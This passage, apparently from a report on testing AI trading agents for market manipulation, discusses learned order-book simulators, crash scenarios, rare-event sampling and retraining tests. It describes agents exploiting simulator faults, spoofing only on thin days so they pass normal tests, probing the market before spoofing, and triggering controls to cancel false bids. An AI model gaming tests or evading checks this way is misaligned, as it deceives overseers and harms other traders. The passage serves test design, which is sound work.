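Nigmatulin and colleagues built the LOB-Impact Benchmark and used it to test five neural generators on five Nasdaq stocks: AMD, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Electronic Arts. The generators were trained on data from January 2022 to December 2025 for eight stocks, including all of these except Electronic Arts. The tests used later data, from January 2026.

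The main test uses the metaorder of 100 child orders from the previous section. For AMD, each child order is for 20 shares, the median size of a market order, and the generator produces about 400 messages between one child order and the next, so a run lasts about 40,000 messages. Nigmatulin and colleagues ran each buying and selling test 1,024 times, spread over 20 trading days, and repeated the runs with the blind control, which hides the metaorder from the generator.

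In all 25 combinations of generator and stock, the price moved at least three times as far as in the blind control, and in 16 of them it moved more than ten times as far. So most of the movement came from the orders that the network generated in response, although it was trained only to predict the next token.

However, the size and shape of the response were wrong. The exponent ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, compared with about 0.5 in real markets under the square-root law. With an exponent of 0.93, the highest for AMD, a metaorder four times as large moves the price 3.6 times as far instead of twice as far. In the table of AMD results, the amplitude is the constant Y from the previous section, and the last column shows how much of the peak impact remained at the end of the shorter test of fading.

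| Generator | LOB-Bench distance from real orders (lower is better) | Exponent | Amplitude | Impact at the end relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real markets | – | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| S5-120M | 0.142 | 0.66 | 2.24 | 1.19 |
| S5-4k | 0.171 | 0.79 | 4.00 | 1.15 |
| Mamba3 | 0.106 | 0.87 | 7.65 | 1.16 |
| Mamba3-4k | 0.128 | 0.93 | 8.38 | 1.36 |
| GDN | 0.139 | 0.90 | 8.57 | 0.88 |

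At these amplitudes, buying 2,000 AMD shares moved the simulated price by 17 to 70 basis points, whereas a real market would have moved by roughly 4. With four of the generators, the price kept rising after the agent stopped buying. GDN's price fell, but it also drifted by 127 ticks when nobody traded, so Nigmatulin and colleagues do not count the fall as evidence that the price impact faded. They found no credible fading in any of the 25 combinations.

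How closely a generator's orders resembled real ones did not predict these results. Mamba3 produced the most realistic AMD orders, but its amplitude was about 15 times too high. On Microsoft shares, the two generators with the least realistic orders had the most realistic amplitudes. On Google shares the ranking was reversed, so a tester can learn almost nothing from a LOB-Bench score about whether the market will react properly.

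Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively attribute the failure to the networks' short memory. A price can return to its old level only if the network retains some trace of that level, and three of the five generators were trained on sequences of 500 messages, long enough to cover one or two of the AMD child orders. The two versions with 4,000-message sequences failed in the same way, but even those sequences cover only a tenth of the metaorder.

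Other researchers report better results for their own models. Li and colleagues find that impact in MarS follows the square-root law, and Zhang and colleagues find the same for M3. Nigmatulin and colleagues object that earlier experiments of this kind did not separate the reaction of other participants from the mechanical effect of using up orders. They did not test MarS or M3, so their result is a reason to run the benchmark on a generator before using it, not proof that every generator fails.

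### How the wrong reaction changes a verdict

Excessive impact makes it too profitable to push a price. Suppose a share trades at $10 and the agent holds a contract that pays out on 10,000 shares at the closing price. It buys 2,000 shares before the close and sells them the next morning. Crossing a two-cent spread costs it $40 for the round trip, and fees might add $12. If the purchases raise the price by 4 basis points, as a real market might, the contract gains $40 and the agent loses money overall. If they raise it by 17 to 70 basis points, the contract gains $170 to $700. An agent that learned in the simulator would bang the close and fail the test, even though it would have no reason to do so live. (The benchmark measured ordinary trading, and a generator might respond differently near the close.)

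The lack of fading has a similar effect. In a real market, the price starts to fall back once the agent stops buying, often before it can sell. In four of the five AMD simulations the price kept rising, so an agent that bought, waited and then sold might gain from its own push. Whether it gained would depend on how far its sales pushed the price back down, which the benchmark did not measure. Nigmatulin and colleagues conclude that such a simulator can reward trading schedules "that a real book would punish".

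The benchmark does not directly test spoofing, because every child order it inserts trades immediately. A generator could overreact to trades and barely react to resting orders, or the reverse. Coletta and colleagues tested resting orders in LOBGAN by keeping a bid for 750 shares at the best price for five minutes. The bid moved the price more than a series of market orders did, but Eisler and colleagues measured the opposite on NASDAQ. An agent would therefore learn to spoof too readily in LOBGAN. The same bid had almost no effect in a historical replay.

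Any simulator learned from order data may also overstate how prices respond to false bids. In recorded data, large bids often come from traders with good news, or arrive when many others are buying, so the price would have risen anyway. A network that learns to predict orders learns that rises follow large bids, and may produce the same rise after a bid that carries no news. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), which evaluates compliance controls for trading agents, acknowledges this problem in its own simulator, where a regression on past data determines the response to displayed orders. Experiments in ABIDES suggested that the true effect of a trader's own order is close to the regression's estimate for small orders near the best price, and smaller than the estimate for other orders. ABIDES is itself a model, as the paper points out, but if the finding is right, a learned market would exaggerate the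 effect of a false bid for 2,000 shares in a book that held 1,200 on each side.

The data may also contain few examples of manipulation. Li and colleagues compared MarS with real trading in a case of manipulation identified by China's securities regulator. The similarity between the simulated and real spreads fell from 0.870 before the manipulation to 0.835 during it, then recovered to 0.873. They present this as a possible way to detect manipulation. For a tester, it is also weak evidence, from a single measure, that the simulator may be less reliable once someone starts to manipulate the market.

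### Agents that exploit the generator

A fault in the generator can earn a learning agent more than skill can. Coletta and colleagues searched LOBGAN for such faults by writing simple strategies that should not make much money in a real market. Three of them made consistent profits:

- A basic market maker quoted the same number of shares on both sides, at a fixed distance from the best prices, and updated its quotes every five seconds.
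- A one-sided trader kept a bid for 200 shares one tick from the best bid and an offer for only 20. The price rose while its bids filled, and it sold everything at the end.
- A third strategy placed a small offer below the best one. LOBGAN prices its new sell orders relative to the best offer, so all of them now arrived at lower prices, and the agent profited by selling ahead of the fall.

They then trained a reinforcement-learning agent whose only inputs were the spread and its own holdings. When it held many shares, it learned to place a large bid and a more distant offer, which pushed up the value of its holdings. When it had sold more than it owned, it placed large offers to push the price down.

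Coletta and colleagues stress that none of this is market manipulation, since they never cancelled an order just to stop it from trading. A tester who applied the European definition might still flag the agent's behavior, because the agent moves the price with lopsided orders to benefit its existing position. The tester would then have to decide whether the agent had learned to manipulate markets or only to exploit LOBGAN.

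Fixing a generator that traders can exploit can make its prices too unstable. Coletta and colleagues traced the one-sided trader's profits to LOBGAN's heavy reliance on the balance of orders at the best prices. When they removed that input, the trader could no longer control the price, but simulated prices moved more than 20% from the day's opening level. A better version measured the balance over a random number of price levels, from one to five. Both the one-sided trader and the basic market maker lost money in it, and prices moved by around 10%.

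It isn't clear, though, that this version is better for testing manipulation. Spoofing works because real traders respond to the balance of the book, so a generator trained or redesigned until one-sided orders never make a profit could let every spoofer pass. Coletta and colleagues recommend erring towards a simulator in which profits are too hard to make, which is sensible for a firm that wants to know whether a strategy will earn money. A tester looking for manipulation has to worry about that error just as much, because it leads to false passes.

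Changing the price reference has fewer drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues express every price in M3 relative to the day's opening price, because a reference that moves with the simulated market lets small errors accumulate. The agent also cannot change the opening price during the day, so it should not be able to drag down everyone else's prices by placing a low offer. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

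Another precaution is to test the agent in several generators trained on different inputs, as Coletta and colleagues recommend for judging profits. If the suspicious behaviour is profitable in only one generator, a fault in that generator is the more likely explanation. Profit in all of them is stronger evidence against the agent, but it is not conclusive because generators can share faults. For example, all five in the LOB-Impact Benchmark produced price impact that was too strong and did not fade.

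The same doubt applies to good results. Li and colleagues trained an agent in MarS to buy a large volume within five minutes. At the start of training, its prices were 6 basis points worse than those of their best simple schedule, and by the end they were 2 to 6 better. They measured both the agent and the schedule inside MarS, so the improvement could come from better trading or from the agent exploiting a fault in the simulated market.

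### Learned generators and hand-built agents compared

Hand-built background agents can run without any recorded orders, whereas a generator needs a great deal. Adding more helps less and less. Zhang and colleagues estimate the prediction error of models like theirs as

L(N, D) = 5.37 + 1.60/N^0.38 + 1.00/D^0.31,

where N is the number of parameters in millions and D the number of training tokens in billions. For a model with 100 million parameters, doubling the data from 32 to 64 billion tokens cuts the error by about 1%, and the formula measures only how well the model predicts orders, not how well it reacts. Data on the right instrument may matter more. In the LOB-Impact Benchmark, amplitudes were between 1.7 and 19 for the four stocks in the training data and between 12 and 50 for Electronic Arts, which was not.

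A tester who builds a market by hand needs data on who sent which orders to get a realistic mixture of traders, but exchange data are usually anonymous. Coletta and colleagues therefore consider hand-built agents unsuitable for realistic tests of trading strategies. This matters less in a test for manipulation, where the tester may mainly want to know whether an agent spoofs when some traders in the market can be fooled.

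Hand-built agents are much easier to audit than learned generators. If a background agent bids whenever bids exceed 60% of the book, a regulator can read the rule and dispute the number, but nobody can read a generator's parameters that way. For LOBGAN, Coletta and colleagues found a partial substitute for reading the parameters. They held one input at an extreme value, ran 60 simulations of 20 minutes each, and compared the price paths with normal ones, which showed that LOBGAN relies on the balance of the book. This method works because LOBGAN has a short list of named inputs, which a model that reads raw messages lacks.

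In a simulator made up of separate traders, a tester can add ten who read the order book, remove them, and attribute any change in the agent's behaviour to them. A simulator learned from order data generates orders without separate traders, so the tester can't make this comparison. The tester also can't count the losses of each type of trader, as Wang, Wellman and their colleagues did, which makes it harder to show that a false bid harmed anyone.

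MarS offers a different form of control. It generates several possible next minutes and keeps the one closest to a scenario the user has chosen. If the scenario includes a price path, this selection works against the agent's effect on the price. In one experiment, the correlation between the simulated and chosen paths was 0.47 without a trading agent and 0.33 with one, so the agent still had some effect. But steering the price makes manipulation look weaker than it otherwise would.

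*Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (Bodor and Carlier, 2025) keeps the structure of the queue-reactive model from the previous section but uses a small neural network to estimate the rate of each type of event from three months of trading in German government bond futures. In the original model, events at each price level depend only on the number of shares waiting there, so a false bid at $9.99 could not make anyone buy at $10.02. The new version lets one level affect another. Before running any simulation, a tester can calculate the rate of purchases at $10.02 with and without the 2,000-share bid and compare the difference with what happens on the exchange after large bids.

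## Building scenarios for crashes, thin markets and other rare conditions

After choosing a hand-built or learned simulator, a tester still has to choose the market conditions to run in it. By default, a learned simulator will mostly produce ordinary days, because its training data contain few others. An agent could trade honestly on those days and manipulate the price on the rare days when hardly anyone else is quoting.

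Suppose the order book from the first section shows a thin day, and on a normal day ten times as many shares wait at each price. The agent holds a contract that pays out on 5,000 shares at the day's last traded price, so raising that price from $10.02 to $10.04 earns it $100. On the thin day, the agent has to buy 700 shares to do this: 200 at $10.02, 400 at $10.03 and 100 at $10.04. If it sells them the next morning at $10.00, it loses $20 on the shares and makes $80 overall. On the normal day, it has to buy 6,100 shares, loses $164 on them and ends up $64 worse off. An agent that has learned when banging the close is profitable would do it only on the thin day, so it would pass a test made up of normal days.

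Spoofing is less predictable. A false bid shifts the balance of a thin book further than that of a deep one, but fewer genuine orders stand in front of it, so the agent is more likely to have to buy. If the traders who read the book have already withdrawn, the bid misleads nobody. *Agentic Limit Order Books* (2026) presents agentic order books as a way to test strategies before and after deployment. These books fall into collapsed, continuous and frozen phases, and the market's response to the same strategy can differ markedly between them. A clean result in one phase is therefore weak evidence about how the agent would behave in another.

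Rare conditions also cause false alarms. When prices fall fast, honest market makers cancel most of their quotes to protect themselves, and a criterion that counts cancellations may flag them. The tester needs to run an honest market maker through the same crashes and thin markets as the agent to see what lawful trading looks like there.

### Three crashes and what a simulator would need

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within the hour. An asset manager had decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to hedge shares it owned. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the manager used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

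By 2:45 p.m. the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, according to the official report by CFTC and SEC staff, quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010). Fundamental sellers, who wanted to change their holdings and not just resell quickly, had together sold more than 80,000 contracts, while fundamental buyers had bought only about 50,000.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, passed contracts back and forth among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about 49% of all trading, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The selling algorithm set its pace by trading volume, regardless of demand, so this reselling could make it sell faster. If reselling doubled one minute's volume from 100,000 contracts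 to 200,000, the algorithm would sell 18,000 contracts in the next minute instead of 9,000. During those 14 seconds the index fell another 1.7%, and the orders to buy futures shrank to $58 million, from $6 billion at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange, CME, stopped trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed.

CME disputed how much weight the report gave this one seller. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the orders were executing, and that the mood of the market was evident well beforehand. A simulation could help to distinguish between the two accounts. If the seller alone explains the crash, the same selling should also crash a calm simulated market. If CME is right, it should do so only when buyers are already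 scarce, a condition the tester would have to build into the scenario.

To recreate the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the simulator needs a seller whose selling rate follows trading volume, fast traders with tight limits on their holdings, buyers who stop buying when prices move too quickly, and an exchange that can pause trading. It also needs some traders who can be fooled. The official report did not blame manipulation for the crash, but US authorities later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing E-Mini futures, including on that day. He pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016.

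The crash of 2 May 2022 began with a typing error. A trader at Citigroup meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but created one worth $444 billion. The FCA found that the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Caproasia's *UK regulators fine Citigroup 79 million for European fat finger equity trade* (2024) reports that European shares fell 8% within minutes. Nordic shares fell the most, so the episode is often called the Nordic flash crash. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million.

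It was a public holiday in the UK, as Stephenson Harwood's *All fingers and thumbs* notes, so many of the usual buyers were probably away. A simulator can reproduce this crash with simpler behaviour than the 2010 crash requires. It needs a seller that keeps selling the same basket across several national markets at once, and order books as thin as on a holiday. A tester can measure holiday depth from recorded orders on past holidays, so this is the easiest of the three crashes to build. A simulator that always used the depth of an average day would need a far larger sale to produce the same fall.

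On 10 October 2025, borrowing drove a collapse in cryptocurrency prices. A trader who buys $10,000 of bitcoin with $1,000 of their own money loses that $1,000 if the price falls by 10%, so the trading platform sells the position first. The forced sale pushes the price down and can trigger another. CVJ.CH's *Krypto Flash Crash Recap* (2025) estimates that platforms liquidated about $20 billion of such positions. Institutional traders first withdrew their orders and spreads widened, then forced sales triggered more forced sales, and finally some platforms briefly showed wrong prices or stopped trading. Bitcoin and ether trading stayed comparatively orderly, while some smaller coins fell by as much as 90% on single platforms and traded about 50% higher a few minutes later.

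A simulator of this crash needs traders with debts, the platforms' rules for closing their positions, and several venues whose prices can drift apart. Without the debts, it would miss one kind of manipulation. An agent that has bet on a price fall could sell just enough to trigger the first forced sale, then profit as further forced sales push the price down. In a simulator where nobody has borrowed, the same sale would move the price only a little and earn the agent nothing.

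### How researchers judge a simulated crash

Researchers have simulated several crashes with agent-based models, and mostly judge them by the price path. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) models a market at a quarter of real scale and gives one distressed fund the selling behaviour of the seller in the 2010 flash crash. The price falls and recovers in the familiar shape of a flash crash. Just before the crash, buy orders briefly drop almost to zero, and because market orders have no price limit, trades can then happen at arbitrarily low prices. As in real markets, the returns also have heavy tails, meaning that extreme price changes are much more common than a bell curve would predict.

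However, the simulated market calms down too soon. Prices stayed volatile for an extended period after the real crash, but the model does not capture this because its traders are zero-intelligence and cannot react to volatility over time. The simulator therefore cannot test whether an agent manipulates in the volatile period after a crash, when order books are still thin but prices have stopped plunging.

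*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) defines a flash crash as a fall of at least 5% below the asset's underlying value within an hour, and a severe one as a fall of at least 10%. In its one-hour market, selling 220,000 shares over five minutes lowers the price by 9.2%, close to the 9% fall in the 2010 flash crash, and the price recovers within minutes. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers it by only 2.6%. The faster sale moves the price almost twice as far per share, an effect that a fixed impact formula fitted to calm days would miss.

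The price in that market changes each second by a factor times the net order flow, plus random noise. This is enough to study whether many trading agents selling at once could cause a crash, which was the paper's purpose. It can't be used to test for spoofing, because only trades move the price. Any spoofing agent would pass the test, even if the simulation matched the crash of 2010 to within a fraction of a percentage point.

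A simulated market can match real prices well without having the right mix of traders. *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016) discusses how, in earlier attempts to calibrate such models, different values for the traders' behaviour could fit the data about equally well. A tester might reproduce the same crash in a market where 2% of traders read the order book and in one where 20% do. Spoofing could be profitable in the second but not in the first. It makes sense to test the agent in both markets rather than only in the one with the slightly better score.

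Data are also scarce, since each kind of crash has happened only a few times. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) uses a language model to propose plausible ranges for the behaviour of each type of trader, with different ranges as the crash unfolds. As the simulated market weakens, the same net order flow moves the price further. The study runs 500 simulations and compares those with and without a crash over 200 observations that end 20 steps before the crash, so that the crash itself doesn't distort the comparison. However, the ranges proposed for market makers in a panic may reflect commentary on past crashes more than what market makers did.

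### From a declared domain to single cases

Developers of self-driving cars face a similar problem, because dangerous moments are rare and differ from each other. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, starts from an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Within that domain, it distinguishes ordinary traffic, critical scenarios such as extremely unlikely events, and failures of the vehicle's own parts. According to *Deliverable 1.5* from PRISSMA, a French research project on testing AI in vehicles, the UN's test method has three levels of scenario: functional (a description in words), logical (ranges of parameters) and concrete (one value for each parameter).

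The same steps work for a trading agent. A firm might declare that its agent trades one stock priced at $10, as long as orders for at least 120 shares are waiting on each side of the market within the three best price levels and messages reach the exchange within half a second. Outside those limits, the agent has to cancel its orders and stop, much as an automated car has to pull over in conditions it can't handle.

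A narrow domain makes the test easier to pass, so it is worth little unless a separate control stops the agent from trading outside it in live markets. This control also needs testing. If it cancels the agent's large bid just after the agent has sold, the log will look like spoofing, and the tester has to find out whether the agent has learned to trigger the control so that its false bids are cancelled.

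A tester might first describe a scenario in which, on a holiday afternoon, another firm starts a large automated sale, most market makers withdraw, and the agent has 5,000 shares to sell before the close. The tester then turns each part into a range of values. The ranges below are illustrative, though past crashes suggest some of their limits.

| Parameter | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Depth: shares waiting on each side, three best levels | 120 to 2,400 | 1% to 20% of a normal 12,000; orders to buy fell to about 1% of their morning level in 2010 |
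| Volatility: typical price change in a minute | 0.1% to 2% | From an ordinary minute to roughly what the index lost in 15 seconds in 2010 |
| Latency: delay of a message to the exchange | 1 to 500 milliseconds | Some platforms stopped briefly in October 2025 |
| Participant mix: background traders who read the balance of the book | 0% to 30% | Poorly known, so the range is wide |
| Participant mix: market makers still quoting, out of ten | 0 to 5 | Honest firms withdraw in a crash |
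| Other firm's sales, as a share of trading | 5% to 30% | The 2010 algorithm aimed for 9% |

A concrete case takes one value from each row: 300 shares a side, 0.6% a minute, 20 milliseconds, 10% of traders reading the book, two market makers and a seller at 9%. The tester runs the afternoon twice with the same random numbers, once with the agent and once with a scripted seller that places only orders meant to be filled. Comparing the runs shows whether the agent got a better price than honest selling would have, and which orders made the difference.

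The values in different rows depend on each other. When market makers leave, depth falls and prices swing more, so a tester who drew each value separately would create markets with five active market makers and an almost empty book. An agent that misbehaves only in those markets has failed under conditions that would never occur. For moderate stress, the tester can estimate these relationships from recorded data, such as how much depth fell when volatility doubled, but for the extremes the tester has to extrapolate and should record that as a guess.

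Like driving tests, trading tests should include cases where success is impossible. For tests in which a car cuts in front of an automated vehicle, the EU regulation requires both cases where the vehicle can avoid a collision and cases where it can't. A trading test could include afternoons when no lawful sequence of orders would sell 5,000 shares at an acceptable price before the close. An agent with a strict target and no lawful way to meet it is under the most pressure to use a false bid. The tester hopes it will instead sell at a poor price or leave shares unsold.

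### Finding the worst cases

Six parameters with five values each give 15,625 combinations, and running each combination 20 times with different random seeds takes 312,500 runs. That may be feasible with simple background agents, but not with a large learned generator. Even a full grid could miss a narrow problem, such as one that appears only at latencies between two of the tested values.

A search can concentrate test runs on the conditions where an agent has most to gain from false orders. The tester starts with perhaps 200 random cases and scores each by how much more a scripted spoofer earns there than an honest seller. The search program then tries new cases near the highest scores and repeats the process. If spoofing has the largest advantage at 400 shares a side with a quick connection, most of the later runs will be near that point, and the tested agent can then trade in those conditions.

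A search for worst-case market conditions shows that a bad case exists, but not how often it occurs, because the search is designed to ignore how likely each case is. It also tends to end up at the edges of the parameter ranges, so the first thing to check about a worst case is whether its market is plausible. Because the search scores conditions using a scripted spoofer, it may miss those that would suit a cleverer manipulator.

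### The arithmetic of rare events

Running the simulator for longer is the obvious alternative, but it does surprisingly little for rare events. If a crash has a chance of 1 in 10,000 on any day, the chance of seeing at least one in 10,000 simulated days is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

If a simulated market crashes on average once in 10,000 days, an agent tested for 10,000 days, or 40 years at 250 trading days a year, still has a 37% chance of never going through a crash. Raising the chance of at least one crash to 95% takes about 30,000 days. One crash gives only a single observation of the agent's behaviour. If the agent spoofs in a tenth of crashes, a crash in which it spoofs occurs on average once in 100,000 days, and a 10,000-day test has only a 9.5% chance of including one.

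Importance sampling makes the rare condition common in the test and corrects for this afterwards. Let f(e) be the real probability of conditions e, and g(e) the probability with which the tester draws them. With M(π, e) equal to 1 if the agent manipulates, as before, the estimated rate of manipulation over n runs is

p = (1/n) · Σ M(π, eᵢ) · f(eᵢ)/g(eᵢ)

Suppose the tester makes half of 10,000 simulated days crash days. Each crash day then gets a weight of 0.0002, which is the real crash rate of 0.0001 divided by the simulated rate of 0.5. If the agent spoofs on 500 crash days and no calm days, its estimated spoofing rate is 500 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000 days. The ordinary method would need 100,000 simulated days to produce one such day on average, while this one gives the tester 500 to study.

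The weight depends on how common crashes are, which nobody knows well. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the estimate would be ten times too low. The test's other result, that the agent spoofs in 10% of crashes, doesn't depend on this guess, so a test report should give it first. The overall rate can also make the agent seem safer than it is. A firm that runs the agent on 1,000 shares for 250 trading days a year has 250,000 share-days, so at a rate of 1 in 100,000 it should expect two or three instances of spoofing a year, probably bunched together because crashes hit many shares at once. Under the CFTC's guidance, a single instance can be enough for a violation.

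Importance sampling can fail here in two ways. First, the tester must give every condition in which the agent might manipulate some chance of occurring. If all the extra days copy 2010 but the agent spoofs on quiet holiday mornings, the test is no better than before. Second, the formula corrects for how often each condition occurs, but this works only if the agent behaves the same way in a given condition however often it has met it. An agent that keeps learning during the test would adapt to a market that crashes every second day, and no weighting could recover the behavior of the agent the firm plans to deploy. The tester therefore has to freeze the policy or reset it to the same starting state before every run.

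### Varying the simulator itself

All the methods so far assume that the simulator responds correctly once the conditions are set. Domain randomization drops that assumption. Robotics engineers use it to train robots in simulation, varying friction, weights or lighting between runs so that a robot can't rely on one inaccurate setting. For a trading agent, the tester would vary the quantities nobody can measure precisely: how far the price moves after a large resting order, how quickly impact fades, what fraction of traders read the book, and how soon they stop believing a false bid.

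Testing a finished policy across many simulator settings is a broader version of repeating the test at low, middle and high impact, and it shows whether a pass depends on one convenient value. The tester should examine the results for each setting, because an average can hide a failure at one of them. For example, an agent that spoofs in 40% of runs at one impact setting and never at nine others has an average of 4%. That might look tolerable even if the one setting is the closest to the firm's own market.

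Randomizing markets during training needs more care. Suppose a false bid earns $1 in half of the training markets and loses $3 in the other half. It loses $1 on average, so an agent that can't tell the markets apart learns not to spoof. The agent looks safe, and may well remain so if the firm stops training it, but retraining it on a real market of the first type would undo what it learned. An agent with a memory might place one small false bid to find out which market it is in, then spoof only if the price responds. A tester who looked only at the average number of false orders could easily miss the probing bids that reveal this strategy.

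Random settings also need limits. If the ranges are so wide that most of the simulated markets could not exist, the agent learns to be overly cautious in every market and passes the test because it barely trades.

### What driving regulators require of a simulator

Driving regulators have set out in much more detail than financial regulators how to show that a simulation is realistic. The EU regulation has a part on simulation credibility, which assesses a simulator's capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. It also distinguishes open-loop testing, where the simulated traffic does not respond to the vehicle, from closed-loop testing, where it does. In market testing, historical replay is open-loop and a reactive simulator is closed-loop.

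| Requirement for a driving simulator | Equivalent for a simulated market |
|---|---|
| State its purpose, assumptions and known limits | List the kinds of manipulation it can't reproduce, such as banging the close where it includes no derivative |
| Identify the parameters that affect results most | Show which of depth, price impact and participant mix change the verdict |
| Compare it with real measurements, against a defined threshold | Compare depth, spreads and price impact with exchange data, including past stress |
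| Estimate the uncertainty in data, parameters and model structure, and add safety margins | Repeat the test in different kinds of simulator and leave room in the pass criterion for their disagreement |
| Keep every version behind the certification data, and be able to rerun random simulations exactly | Keep the simulator, policy and random numbers so that a regulator can repeat a run |

The manufacturer has to collect all this in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests. The outcome defines the envelope, the range of conditions in which the simulator's results may count as evidence. A trading regulator could do the same without deciding how good a simulated market has to be in general. If a firm showed that its simulator is credible down to a fifth of normal market depth, for example, it would need other evidence, or a control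 that stops trading, for thinner markets.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, an amendment from March 2026, adds rules for cars that park themselves. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can ask for extra scenarios within the declared domain, so the manufacturer doesn't decide alone what counts as a hard case.

The responsible UN forum then adopted its own regulation on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that an automated system is at least as safe as a competent human driver, using evidence from validated simulation, test tracks and public roads. UN News (2026) adds that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an explanatory proposal on the draft, under which assessors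 can choose scenarios for confirmatory tests with the manufacturer's safety claims in mind, and any virtual test should stay within what the simulator can do.

The UN rules on automated driving don't treat a pass in simulation as sufficient. Minutes of a March 2026 meeting, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), record that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. So the field with the most developed scenario testing has moved away from relying on a fixed set of tests to decide whether a system is safe. Much of the detail is still open, and officials were refining the guidance on interpreting the rules for a meeting in September 2026. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global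 Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls the rules the beginning of a framework, not the definitive validation of the technology.

### Roads stay the same, traders learn

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with driving is that traders adapt, while a car's physics stays fixed. Wet asphalt is as slippery after a car's approval as before, and tyres don't change their grip because many cars now have the same braking software. But once enough traders have lost money to a false bid, they stop trusting large bids one cent below the best price, and a simulator fitted to last year's data overstates what spoofing earns. If the tested agent becomes popular, other firms will learn to predict it and trade against it, and it will meet conditions that didn't exist when the tester drew up the scenarios.

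Exchanges and regulators change the market as well. US share trading now has Limit Up-Limit Down, a rule that pauses trading in a share whose price moves too far too fast. A faithful reconstruction of the crash of 6 May 2010 would leave this rule out, so it would show how the agent behaves in a crash that can no longer unfold in the same way. New kinds of crash may also appear, such as one in which most of the sellers are language models, which no library of past crashes contains. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund warned in July 2026 that market participants' adoption of AI could lead to herding and flash crashes, according to *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026).

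Other road users learn too, so driving is less fixed than this suggests. Pedestrians may step out more readily in front of cars they know will always stop. But a driver rarely gains much from deceiving an automated car, whereas a trader who works out how an agent reacts can make money from it every day. A car manufacturer can also check its simulator by braking a real car on a wet test track and comparing the stopping distances. A trading firm can't place false bids on a real exchange to check whether its simulated traders react correctly, because that would be spoofing.

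The analogy holds best for the parts of a market that work like machinery. The rules for matching orders, the pause after a sharp fall, the delay of a message and the formula for closing a borrower's position are written down or measurable, so a simulator can reproduce them accurately. A certificate for those parts could remain valid until they change. A certificate that covers other traders' reactions needs an expiry date, and a new check after any crash in which real traders behaved in ways the scenarios didn't include.

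## Searching for manipulation in the simulator

Once the simulated market reacts and the scenarios are ready, the tester has to look for manipulation. There are three ways to do it:

- Watching: the tester freezes the policy, lets it trade through many runs and examines the orders it sent.
- Provoking: the tester keeps the policy frozen but makes manipulation more tempting, for example by adding traders who are easy to fool or by setting a sales target that honest trading can't meet.
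- Retraining: the tester takes the same design (the same learning algorithm, inputs, possible actions and reward), trains it from scratch in a market where manipulation pays, and examines what it learned.

Watching and provoking test the policy that the firm plans to deploy, while retraining creates new policies and shows what the design could learn to do. An agent that learned in a market where nobody read the order book may never place a false bid, however hard the tester provokes it. But a fresh copy of the same design might learn to spoof within days in a market with traders it can fool. That possibility matters a great deal to a firm that retrains its agent every night, and much less to one that never updates it.

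In the notation of the first section, watching and provoking look for conditions e in which M(π, e) = 1 for one fixed policy π. Retraining draws new policies π′ from the training procedure and estimates how often they turn out to be manipulators:

q = P(M(π′, e) = 1 for at least one tested e)

A few retraining runs can easily miss the problem. If q is 10%, five runs have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of producing no manipulator, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

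| | Retraining produces manipulators | Retraining produces none |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen policy manipulates | The firm has to change the reward or the available actions, since another training run may well end the same way | The conduct probably came from somewhere else, such as earlier training on other data |
| The frozen policy does not manipulate | This version may be acceptable, but every update needs a new test | The best available result, though only as good as the search |

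Retraining is harder to apply to an agent that runs on a language model, because a trading firm rarely trains the model itself. If the firm plans to let the agent keep notes on its past profits in live trading, or to fine-tune it on them, the nearest equivalent is to do the same in the simulator.

### Early experiments

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) treats spoofing as a learning problem in a very small model. A trader holds two futures contracts in a rising market and wants to reach a target portfolio. The possible portfolios form a grid of six squares, and each purchase or sale moves the trader one square. One square is blocked, representing a contract that nobody will currently sell. From one of the starting positions, an honest trader needs four trades to go around the block, while a spoofer can move it out of the way and reach the target in two.

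Each trade cost 1 and reaching the target earned 1. Spoofing was among the best actions in most positions, usually tied with honest trading. Raising the cost of spoofing to 4.53, as a regulator's fine might, left only honest actions optimal. Making spoofing less reliable worked less well. Even when it succeeded only one time in ten, spoofing was still among the best actions in some positions.

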